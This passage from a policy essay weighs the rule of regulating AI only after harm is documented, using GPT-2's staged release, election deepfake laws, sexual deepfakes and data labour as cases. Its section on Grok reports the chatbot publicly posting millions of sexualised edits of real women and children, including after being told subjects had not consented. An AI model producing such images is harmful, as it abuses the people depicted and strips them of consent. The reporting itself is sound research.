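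McGuffie and Newhouse's experiment with GPT-3 showed that the text was easy to get, which addresses part of step 4 but not most of the other steps. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and fake intimate images. They concluded that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk.

The marginal-risk test is stricter than the documented-harm rule in one way, because it counts only the harm that AI adds. Suppose fraudsters steal £100 million in a year, and the next year, when they write half their letters with a language model, they steal £103 million. Police could document about £50 million of fraud involving AI, but the model may have added only £3 million. A believer in the documented-harm rule could restrict the model because of the £50 million, while someone who wanted evidence of marginal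 risk would consider the £3 million.

In another way the test is more lenient, because step 4 allows analysis as well as evidence of past harm. A researcher could pass it with a good experiment before anyone had been defrauded. Kapoor and colleagues don't ask governments to wait, and they stress that the risk will change as models and defences do. They also call the current evidence weak, which doesn't mean they consider the risk small.

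If developers measure each model's marginal risk against the previous model, every release may look harmless even when the combined increase in harm is large. For example, ten releases that each raise fraud by 3 per cent raise it by about a third in total. Developers therefore have to use a fixed baseline, such as the level of harm in the year before any such model was available.

### GPT-2, 2019

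On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam in bulk. Nobody had documented any of this. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full version on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

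OpenAI used some of that time to look for evidence. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, where McGuffie and Newhouse worked, trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. A survey by researchers at Cornell found that readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version already available. In November the company said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, although it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

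People who favor waiting for documented harm treat the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm, and they may be right. The model's text became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and spammers had little use for it. But OpenAI would have reported the same lack of strong evidence of misuse if delaying the release had prevented misuse, or if people had misused the model where OpenAI wasn't looking. OpenAI also made its report before the full model was available, when the public had tested only the smaller versions.

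The delay probably couldn't have achieved much anyway. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. From then on, anyone determined to misuse a model of that size could do so.

Researchers who cared about the social effects of AI disagreed about the decision. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, told The Verge that software could now fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose and drown out everybody else. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading fear and obstructing science. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought the model was ordinary progress and that the announcement had set off hysteria in the press. They disagreed mainly about whether outsiders could be trusted with the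 model and whether OpenAI could be trusted to decide. This split didn't follow the later one between harms critics and people worried about catastrophe.

Anandkumar's complaint matters for the documented-harm rule because a company that withholds a model may prevent misuse but also delay the research that would document other harms. Kapoor and colleagues point out that when outsiders can examine a technology, they find problems its developers missed, especially if the outsiders belong to the groups it harms. Some of the evidence that Bender and colleagues cited came from outsiders who had studied GPT-2 and its training data.

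The staged release did little harm, and no government imposed it, so it is better evidence about caution by developers than about early laws. OpenAI did lose credibility, though. People still bring up GPT-2 when a company calls a new model dangerous, which is one way a false alarm that does little direct harm can make a later warning less effective.

### Laws against election deepfakes

American states provide a better test, because their legislatures passed laws based on a forecast, before any deepfake had changed the result of an American election. In 2019 Texas made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California banned the malicious distribution of deceptive audio, pictures or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless the material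 carried a label, and let the candidate sue. The California law had an expiry date, which the legislature later extended.

Neither law seems to have led to a notable conviction or judgment. It seems more likely that there was little to prosecute in the first years than that the laws deterred people, since hardly anyone who made political fakes had probably heard of them. (The section on misinformation covers the effects of deepfakes in later elections.) The Texas legislature also guessed wrong about the form of the threat. Its law covered only video, but the best-known American case so far, in January 2024, was a phone call to New Hampshire voters in a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice. Prosecutors there charged the political consultant responsible under older laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him. The Federal Communications Commission fined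 him $6 million, using its existing powers over misleading caller information.

Many more states passed such laws after 2022, and more than two dozen had one by 2025. California went furthest. Its September 2024 law extended the period to 120 days before an election, covered fakes of election officials and voting machines as well as candidates, and let almost anyone who received a fake sue over it. A companion law required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice, immediately sued to challenge the laws.

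Within weeks a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law because it would suppress satire and other protected speech. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, finding that the first law violated the First Amendment and that the one for platforms conflicted with Section 230, which protects them from liability.

Minnesota's ban did better, at least at first. In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend it, mainly for procedural reasons. Kohls had labelled his videos as parody, so he was not at risk under the law, and the legislator who sued with him had waited too long. The judge also threw out a statement on the danger of deepfakes from the state's misinformation expert, because it cited articles that a chatbot had invented.

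These defeats would not have surprised Chesney and Citron. The legislatures had accepted their forecast but ignored their advice against a flat ban.

American courts already apply something close to the documented-harm rule to speech. A state that restricts speech because of its content usually has to show that there is a real problem and that no milder measure would solve it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. There is good reason to be this strict, because politicians have an interest in suppressing mockery of themselves just before an election and can always predict that it will mislead somebody. That reason doesn't apply to a law that makes a company keep records of its customers.

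Even someone who favors waiting for documented harm could accept what Congress did about deepfakes. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) notes that Congress passed two laws that told federal agencies to support research into deepfakes and report on them, but did not ban anything.

### An experiment on warnings

In two online experiments in 2020, Ternovski and colleagues tested whether warnings about deepfakes cause harm themselves. In the first, 1,396 participants watched a clip in which an actor playing a politician promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things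 they had never said.

Afterwards the participants rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real recording. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the warning seems to have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the videos apart.

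In the second experiment, 1,925 participants, all of whom knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican, watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 per cent. It also reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

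These are sizeable effects for a few sentences of text. But the warning about fakes appeared directly above the video, so people who read it will suspect that it refers to that clip. News reports about deepfakes usually reach people days or months before they see a politician speak, and Ternovski and colleagues didn't measure how fast the suspicion fades. They also note that their sample was not representative, that Romney is an unusual Republican, and that other kinds of warning might work better. Some training does seem to help people spot deepfakes a little.

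The first experiment is also limited because its deepfake showed the same actor making the same speech as the real recording, so participants could detect it only from flaws in the picture. A voter who sees a deepfake of a candidate can also consider whether the candidate would plausibly say such a thing. A warning might help voters make that judgment even if it doesn't help them notice visual flaws.

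Warnings about deepfakes have probably hurt at least one person outside the laboratory. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had altered the video. The officer who made the arrest said he had judged it fake with his "naked eye". He would probably not have reached that conclusion if he had never heard of deepfakes.

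The result is awkward for Chesney and Citron because it supports their forecast of a liar's dividend, and they expected their own warnings to increase that dividend. So forecasters should perhaps be careful how they address the public. That doesn't mean legislators should wait, since they can require platforms to trace the source of a fake without telling voters to distrust what they see.

### Who pays while governments wait

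The inequality adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. When a government waits, the developer and most users keep the benefits, while the first victims suffer the harm that becomes the evidence for protecting everybody else. Thierer answers that people adapt and that victims can use existing law, above all by suing. Suing works when a victim can find the person responsible and he has money, but it works badly for a woman whose harasser is anonymous, as the history of sexual deepfake laws shows.

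Supporters of waiting can reply that early restrictions also hurt people who never agreed to them, such as a patient who dies because a useful drug arrives late. They are right, so neither side can win the argument just by pointing to victims. But it seems reasonable to ask more of a policy whose harms fall on a few people who never agreed to take the risk. If the public gains from letting developers experiment, it could at least compensate the people who are hurt. The documented-harm rule doesn't include compensation, though a government could add it.

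Harm also stays undocumented when nobody looks for it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis programs that three companies were already selling. The programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time, and that of lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time.

Just as little is known about propaganda. The New Atlantis objects that people who warn of AI propaganda are often speculating, but adds that there is little systematic public information about how much foreign governments use it. The second point weakens the first, because if hardly anyone has counted cases, the lack of documented harm is poor evidence that the harm is rare.

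Even documented harm may not be enough to prompt regulation. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* cites research suggesting that American policymakers begin to support regulation only after several failures have made headlines. Its example of a harm that got little attention in Congress is the software Uber used to check drivers' identities, which locked transgender drivers out of the app. Journalists had reported this by 2018, and a witness mentioned it at a congressional hearing in 2019, but the paper found no other discussion of it in Congress.

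## Deepfake sexual abuse and data labour: what happened

Sexual deepfakes and the exploitation of data workers already had victims when the critics raised them, so only the scale of these harms was uncertain. Researchers have since counted videos, images and survey answers, but these counts don't show how many people were harmed. There isn't even a reliable estimate of the total number of data workers.

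### From one video to 14,678

The Reddit forum for deepfakes opened on 2 November 2017, according to Anderson, of Stanford University. On 11 December, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), published by the news site Motherboard, reported on a video that put the actor Gal Gadot's face on a pornographic performer's body. This was the first widely known reported case. Reddit, Twitter and other websites soon banned such videos, according to VICE's *“Deepfake” videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing*. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, five months before the date on Chesney and Citron's draft. The companies acted on individual cases, without knowing how many videos there were.

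Deeptrace, which made deepfake-detection software, published the first count in autumn 2019. Its *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019) reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96 per cent were non-consensual pornography. The four biggest deepfake pornography sites had received more than 134 million views. The total number of deepfake videos had been 7,964 seven months earlier (Tech Brew, 2019), so it had grown by 84 per cent. Every pornographic deepfake that Deeptrace found was of a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. This evidence supported Chesney and Citron's expectation that most victims would be female.

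Deeptrace counted videos, though, and one famous actor might appear in hundreds of them. It searched only the English-language internet and found mostly celebrities. Its total would not have included a fake that a boy sent to his classmates, or the video that a man on Discord said he had made of a girl from his old high school. The company also had a commercial reason to find a large problem. Still, the count was good evidence that the supply of deepfakes was growing fast and that people were using the technology much more for pornography than for politics.

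Two states had already changed their laws. Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate pictures without consent to cover synthetic ones from 1 July 2019, and California gave victims the right to sue that October. Virginia therefore acted before anyone had published a measurement, but it had little need of one because it was only extending an existing offence to pictures made in a new way.

### Asking people whether it happened to them

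A better estimate of how many people were affected came four years later. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Of these, 2.2 per cent said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them since they turned 18. The figure was highest in Australia, at 3.7 per cent.

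Umbach and colleagues think the true figure could be higher, since many victims never find out and some may have avoided a survey on this subject. They also left out respondents who weren't sure whether the video of them was a deepfake. But surveys can overestimate how common rare experiences are. If one respondent in a hundred had ticked "yes" carelessly or as a joke, nearly half of the reported cases would be false.

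Men in the survey were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had made such a video of them (1.6 per cent against 0.7), although Deeptrace had found no videos of men. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers target men with fakes that never appear on a public website, and that the actors and musicians in the public videos rarely answer surveys. That seems plausible, and it means that anyone who relied only on the public videos would have missed a whole group of victims. The survey alone might leave the impression that the abuse falls mainly on men.

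Older forms of abuse were far more common than deepfake abuse in 2023. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which analysed the same survey, found that 22.6 per cent of respondents reported at least one of five kinds of abuse involving intimate images, such as secret filming or the theft of pictures from a phone. The survey took place before deepfake tools became as cheap and easy to use as they are now. At the time, a sceptic could fairly have said that deepfakes added little to an already enormous problem.

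Umbach and colleagues also point out that Australia and South Korea had high rates despite having relevant laws, and conclude that legislation isn't enough to deter people. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because countries where the abuse is common have more reason to legislate against it.

### Children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed about two-thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe category in British law. Trained analysts viewed each video, so there is little doubt about what the videos contain. However, the analysts see only what the public reports and what they find in their own searches, so the total on the internet may not have grown 260-fold. Much of the increase is probably real, since video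 generators improved greatly during 2025.

In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had reported someone turning pictures of them into sexual deepfakes within the past year. In the worst-affected countries this was one child in 25. In the 2023 survey, about one adult in 45 reported this happening at any point in their adult lives, so the abuse seems to have become more common or to affect children more, and quite possibly both. The surveys differed too much to separate the two. Both estimates depend on what victims know and are willing to tell an interviewer.

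In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies, received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025. Bloomberg found that Amazon had sent the vast majority of them after finding abuse images in data it had gathered for training AI. Those images were mostly real photographs that investigators already knew about, so treating the total as a count of synthetic images would greatly overstate their number.

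### Grok, January 2026

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added picture editing to its chatbot Grok. Anyone on Musk's social network X could reply to a photograph and tell Grok's account how to change it. Grok accepted requests such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

Other software could already make such fakes, but Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok required much less work from the user. Previously an abuser had to find a suitable program, upload pictures of the victim, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere. On X the photograph was usually there already, and after a single request Grok posted the altered version publicly in the same conversation, where the victim and her followers could see it.

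On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Users had Grok undress women and children, pose them sexually and cover them in fluids. Some of the women were famous, while others seemed to be ordinary X users. One of them wrote on 5 January, "I didn’t give you my permission".

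Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. The first estimate appeared on 5 January in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53 per cent contained people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. The sample ran from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly, so it covers only the beginning of the surge.

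Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images of women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. People then checked a selection. They estimated that 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or about 1.8 million, were sexual images of women.

The third estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, which sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days at random. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which lists 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives about three million sexualised images. This is higher than the newspaper's estimate partly because it includes men and children and covers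 two more days. The definition of "sexualised" was also broad, covering anyone in underwear or swimwear.

Both figures are counts of images, not of abused people, and one woman might appear in fifty images. The researchers did not check whether the people shown had consented. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, and some images may not have shown real people. But even if four-fifths of the newspaper's 1.8 million images were harmless for these reasons, Grok would still have posted 360,000 abusive images in nine days.

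The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled up to estimate about 23,000 on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that number is the middle of a range. By chance alone, a sample of this size could easily have contained anywhere from about 82 to 123 such images, which corresponds to roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. Mistakes in judging who is a child could widen the range.

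Within days, on 8 January, X limited image creation on its site to paying users. The following week it said that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. These limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still up on 15 January.

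The abuse on X became rarer but did not stop. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined the 50,041 that included a Grok-generated image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had fulfilled a request for a sexual image of a real person. One researcher read all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of those examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without those the share is 2.94 per cent.

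Comparing this 3 per cent with January's 65 per cent would exaggerate the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition that required an explicit request. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, and the real share was higher if users or moderators had deleted the worst images first. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, which is probably the most useful finding for anyone who wants to reduce the abuse. About 81 per cent of the targets appeared to be women. The researchers classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but that figure is uncertain because their model identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

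### What regulators did

Regulators opened investigations quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The governments of India and Malaysia also opened investigations, and several countries temporarily banned Grok. The European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create.

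Ofcom could investigate what users shared on X, but Britain's Online Safety Act did not let it pursue the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that by 14 October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken its duties. The same article mentions a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexual images of people even after users told it that the subjects had not consented.

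The European case was also undecided in early December, eleven months after the flood. That week a new European ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban or should have enforced its existing law. X had published three annual risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. None treated Grok as a risk, and X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave out a chatbot built into its own platform. If she is right, European law already required X to anticipate this kind of harm, but X could act as though only documented harm counted because nobody made it carry out the assessment properly.

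X also made harm harder to document. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the company blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching synthetic sexual images on the platform. Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over data it collected from X for an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending in January 2026. A government that waits for documented harm depends on outside researchers, whom a company under suspicion has good reason to block.

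### The Take It Down Act

The first American federal law against sexual deepfakes of this kind came more than seven years after the Gadot video. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The act criminalises publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent, whether real or synthetic, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal provisions applied immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. That duty began on 19 May 2026, four months after the flood of such pictures from Grok.

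The table gives the time elapsed since the first widely known report, on 11 December 2017. It uses the publication date for research.

| Date | Event | Kind of step | Years since first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Press report on the Gadot video | Reported case | 0 |
| July 2018 | Chesney and Citron's draft | Warning by legal scholars | 0.6 |
| July 2019 | Virginia's amended law takes effect | State law | 1.6 |
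| October 2019 | Count of 14,678 videos | Measurement of supply | 1.8 |
| February 2024 | Survey of adults in ten countries | Measurement of victims | 6.2 |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act signed | Federal law | 7.4 |
| May 2026 | Platforms' removal duty begins | Federal enforcement | 8.4 |
| December 2026 | European ban on nudification tools | Restriction on AI systems | 9.0 |

The 2019 count came little more than a year after the scholars' warning. The federal law took another five and a half years, during which Congress let several bills on intimate images fail. Its members could have cited the count in any of those years, so missing evidence can't explain the long delay unless they were waiting for a survey of victims, and there is no sign that they were.

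Early evidence about the law's effects is discouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three websites where people share sexual deepfakes, from November 2024 to September 2025. MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such videos, shut down within a week of the House vote because a company it depended on withdrew its service. To estimate what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown, the researchers predicted activity in the three sites' deepfake sections from activity in their other pornographic sections. Actual activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three sites, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was taking material down.

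This doesn't show that the law failed, because the removal duty had not yet begun and the study can't separate the effect of the vote from that of MrDeepfakes closing. Users of a closed site are also likely to move to open ones, so activity there can rise even if the total falls. On one of the three sites, activity had begun to increase before the vote, perhaps because the tools were improving. The evidence better supports Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's conclusion that closing one large site and passing a law were not enough to suppress the activity.

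### Data workers

From the beginning, there was better evidence about data workers than about deepfakes. *Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri that DeepMind's researchers cited, described years of research among people in India and the United States who did small online tasks, such as labelling pictures, for companies that presented the results as automatic. The workers spent unpaid hours looking for tasks, and a platform could close their accounts without explanation. Some also valued working from home and choosing their hours. Interviews can show how such work is organised and what people think of it, but not how common each experience is.

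Kotaro Hara and colleagues had already measured the pay in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), which recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. Median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent of the workers earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. Not all of the tasks were for training AI, since academics also use the site for surveys, and the sample included only workers who had chosen to install the recording software. Still, the low pay had been measured three years before the paper on stochastic parrots appeared, which makes that paper's omission of labour harder to excuse.

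In the best-known case, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to help make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers, employed by the San Francisco outsourcing company Sama, read and labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama ended its contracts with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early.

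Perrigo had contracts and payslips, so the wages are well established, but the workload is disputed. Workers described reading between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Four people's accounts can't represent all the workers on the project, let alone data workers in general, but a government doesn't need a representative sample to decide that people who read about child abuse all day should have access to a counsellor.

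The Kenyan work also shows how a developer can protect its customers while moving part of the harm to workers. Bender and colleagues had warned that language models would produce abusive text. OpenAI was trying to prevent this with a filter, but it needed people to read abusive text to build it.

Since then, most of the new evidence has come from lawsuits and organisations that campaign for workers. More than 180 former Facebook moderators have sued Meta and Sama in Kenya, where the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the case against Meta could go ahead. A psychiatrist who examined 144 of them found that most had severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for the examination as part of the case, and there was no comparison group, so the proportion can't be applied to other moderators. They also removed posts rather than preparing training data, although the two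 jobs can involve much the same material.

In the United States, workers sued the data-labelling company Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025. Some said it had wrongly treated them as independent contractors and underpaid them. Others said violent and disturbing prompts had injured them psychologically. Its competitor Surge AI faced similar claims about employment status in May 2025. Courts may reject these allegations. Also in May 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported that the Department of Labor had dropped an investigation into Scale AI's compliance with wage law.

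A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers, by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. A trade union is likely to hear from people with grievances, so the survey is a poor guide to the whole workforce, but it does show that low pay and unpaid waiting aren't confined to poor countries. The *Data Workers' Inquiry*, which Gebru's institute helps to run, relies less on statistics and has workers investigate their own workplaces. Workers can discover things an outsider would miss, but the project chose people who wanted to describe bad conditions.

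### Forecast or description?

In 2023, the harms critics wrote about exploitation of data workers that was already happening, so they didn't need a forecast to justify their demands. Their only prediction was the assumption that this exploitation would grow with the industry.

The data labour industry has grown. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI. It is much less clear whether exploitation has grown in proportion. Developers now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult material, and Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. A rising average wage could hide a large group of people who still earn two dollars an hour. Nobody knows how large that group is. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 and 435 million people did paid work through online platforms,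 but that wide range also includes translators and designers.

Documentation has brought these workers little protection. Under a 2024 European Union directive, people who work through digital platforms are presumed to be employees when the platform controls them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, eight years after researchers measured median pay of $2 an hour. The directive covers only work done within the Union, so it does not protect someone in Nairobi who labels text for a European company.

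### What a government could have done in 2018

A documented-harm rule would have allowed a government to act against sexual deepfakes in 2018 if it accepted reported cases as evidence. One case was reported in December 2017, and many more followed within weeks. If the government required a count of videos, it would have had to wait until autumn 2019, and if it required an estimate of how many people were affected, until 2024. The rule could therefore have delayed action by up to six years, depending on what counted as documentation.

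The rule makes even less difference for data workers. Their pay had been measured by 2018, and a minimum wage or a right to counselling doesn't restrict an AI system anyway. Much deepfake legislation doesn't either. Virginia, and later Congress, punished people who shared the pictures but did not restrict the software.

The rule matters more for the tools themselves, where it is ambiguous in a second way. It requires harm from "the system", but a new product is, strictly, a new system. Sexual deepfakes had been documented for eight years when xAI gave Grok its editing feature, yet nobody could have shown that this feature had hurt anyone, because it was new. On a narrow reading, a regulator would have had to let xAI release it and wait for victims. On a broader reading, evidence about earlier tools counts against any new one that does the same thing, so the regulator could have demanded safeguards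 before the release.

The narrow reading would have allowed a lot of harm before officials could act, even though the harm was documented unusually quickly. AI Forensics published its figures on 5 January, five days after Musk's post. If Grok produced images at a steady rate, it had already posted about 2.4 million by then, more than half of the nine-day total. The broader reading avoids this delay but loses much of the rule's appeal to people like Thierer, because officials must judge whether a new product is similar enough to an old one to be dangerous. That judgement is easy for a tool that undresses people in photographs. The European ban covers the whole category in advance, so if a company launches such a tool in Europe in 2027, a regulator can stop it before it harms anybody.

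## Misinformation and content pollution: what happened

Sexual deepfakes and badly paid data work harm particular people, whom researchers can find and interview. The forecasts about misinformation and content pollution concerned whole societies, and their record is mixed. False and synthetic material is now easy to find and count. There is much less evidence that it has changed what people believe, and hardly any that it has changed an election result.

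### A bet with a deadline

One early forecast had clear terms because it was a bet. In June 2018, Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. The video had to pass two million views before anyone debunked it, according to the *Wired* report quoted in Political Wire's *Will deepfakes disrupt the midterm elections* (2018). The prize was a Manhattan cocktail for Crootof or tiki drinks for the sceptics, according to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018).

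Hwang won the bet, as nobody has identified a deepfake from 2018 that met the terms. On 13 December 2018, he wrote in Undark's *How worried should we be about deepfakes* that the technology had not appeared in that year's American midterms, and that he expected it not to matter much in 2020 either. He thought propagandists were practical and wanted to spread as many lies as possible for as little money as possible, while deepfakes still took data, computing power and expertise. A cruder trick would do, such as the speeded-up video the White House had shared that autumn, which seemed to show a CNN reporter, Jim Acosta, assaulting an intern.

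On the last day of the year, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight since a stroke, giving a New Year's address. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later some soldiers attempted a coup. Analysts found no sign that the video had been faked. The case would not have won Crootof her bet, since Bongo was not campaigning and the video was probably real, but it does fit the worry that people would stop believing genuine recordings.

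A lost bet about six months of 2018 is weak evidence against a forecast with no deadline, like Chesney and Citron's. Hany Farid, an expert on detecting doctored images, did give dates. In a July 2018 Associated Press report reproduced by beSpacific, he said he expected to see deepfakes in that year's midterms and the 2020 election. Neither election confirmed his forecast. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) found that deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 election and that cruder material was more effective, such as a video in which a crease in Joe Biden's shirt passed for a hidden wire.

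In late 2022, Henry Ajder, who studies synthetic media, said in The Atlantic's *We Haven't Seen the Worst of Fake News* that there had been nothing like a hyperrealistic fake video of a presidential candidate that swung voters. In the same article, Aviv Ovadya, known for his early warnings about synthetic media, predicted that anyone would probably be able to type a prompt and refine the result into a compelling video in less than five years. It took about three years, but the forecasts of what such videos would do to elections have so far been wrong.

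Ovadya's explanation for this was that the alarm worked. Social media companies had no deepfake policies until people frightened them into writing some. But those policies can't explain the outcome in 2018, because Facebook and Twitter didn't announce their bans until early 2020. Hwang's explanation, that lying already took little effort, covers the whole period.

### Supply and demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that three fears about generative AI were overblown. People feared it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

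On quantity, they argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Anyone who wants a false story can already find one for free. Most internet users see very little misinformation, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions see most of it. Ten times as many false articles would still compete for the same few readers.

Simon and colleagues pointed out that AI can improve the quality of honest journalism as well as misinformation. People read so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall. They also thought that most of the cost of tailored misinformation was in reaching readers, and that AI had reduced only the cost of writing it. Political advertising has small effects because it is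 hard to change people's minds.

This is a strong argument about articles and pictures. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it covers wealthy democracies with a competitive press, and they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. In a footnote, they also set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. A chatbot in conversation doesn't compete for attention the way an article does, and some of the most worrying later evidence comes from conversations.

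### The elections of 2024

About half the world's population lived in countries that held elections in 2024, which made the year a good test of the forecasts about misinformation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database compiled by *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used an AI copy of his own voice to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used synthetic newsreaders to avoid arrest.

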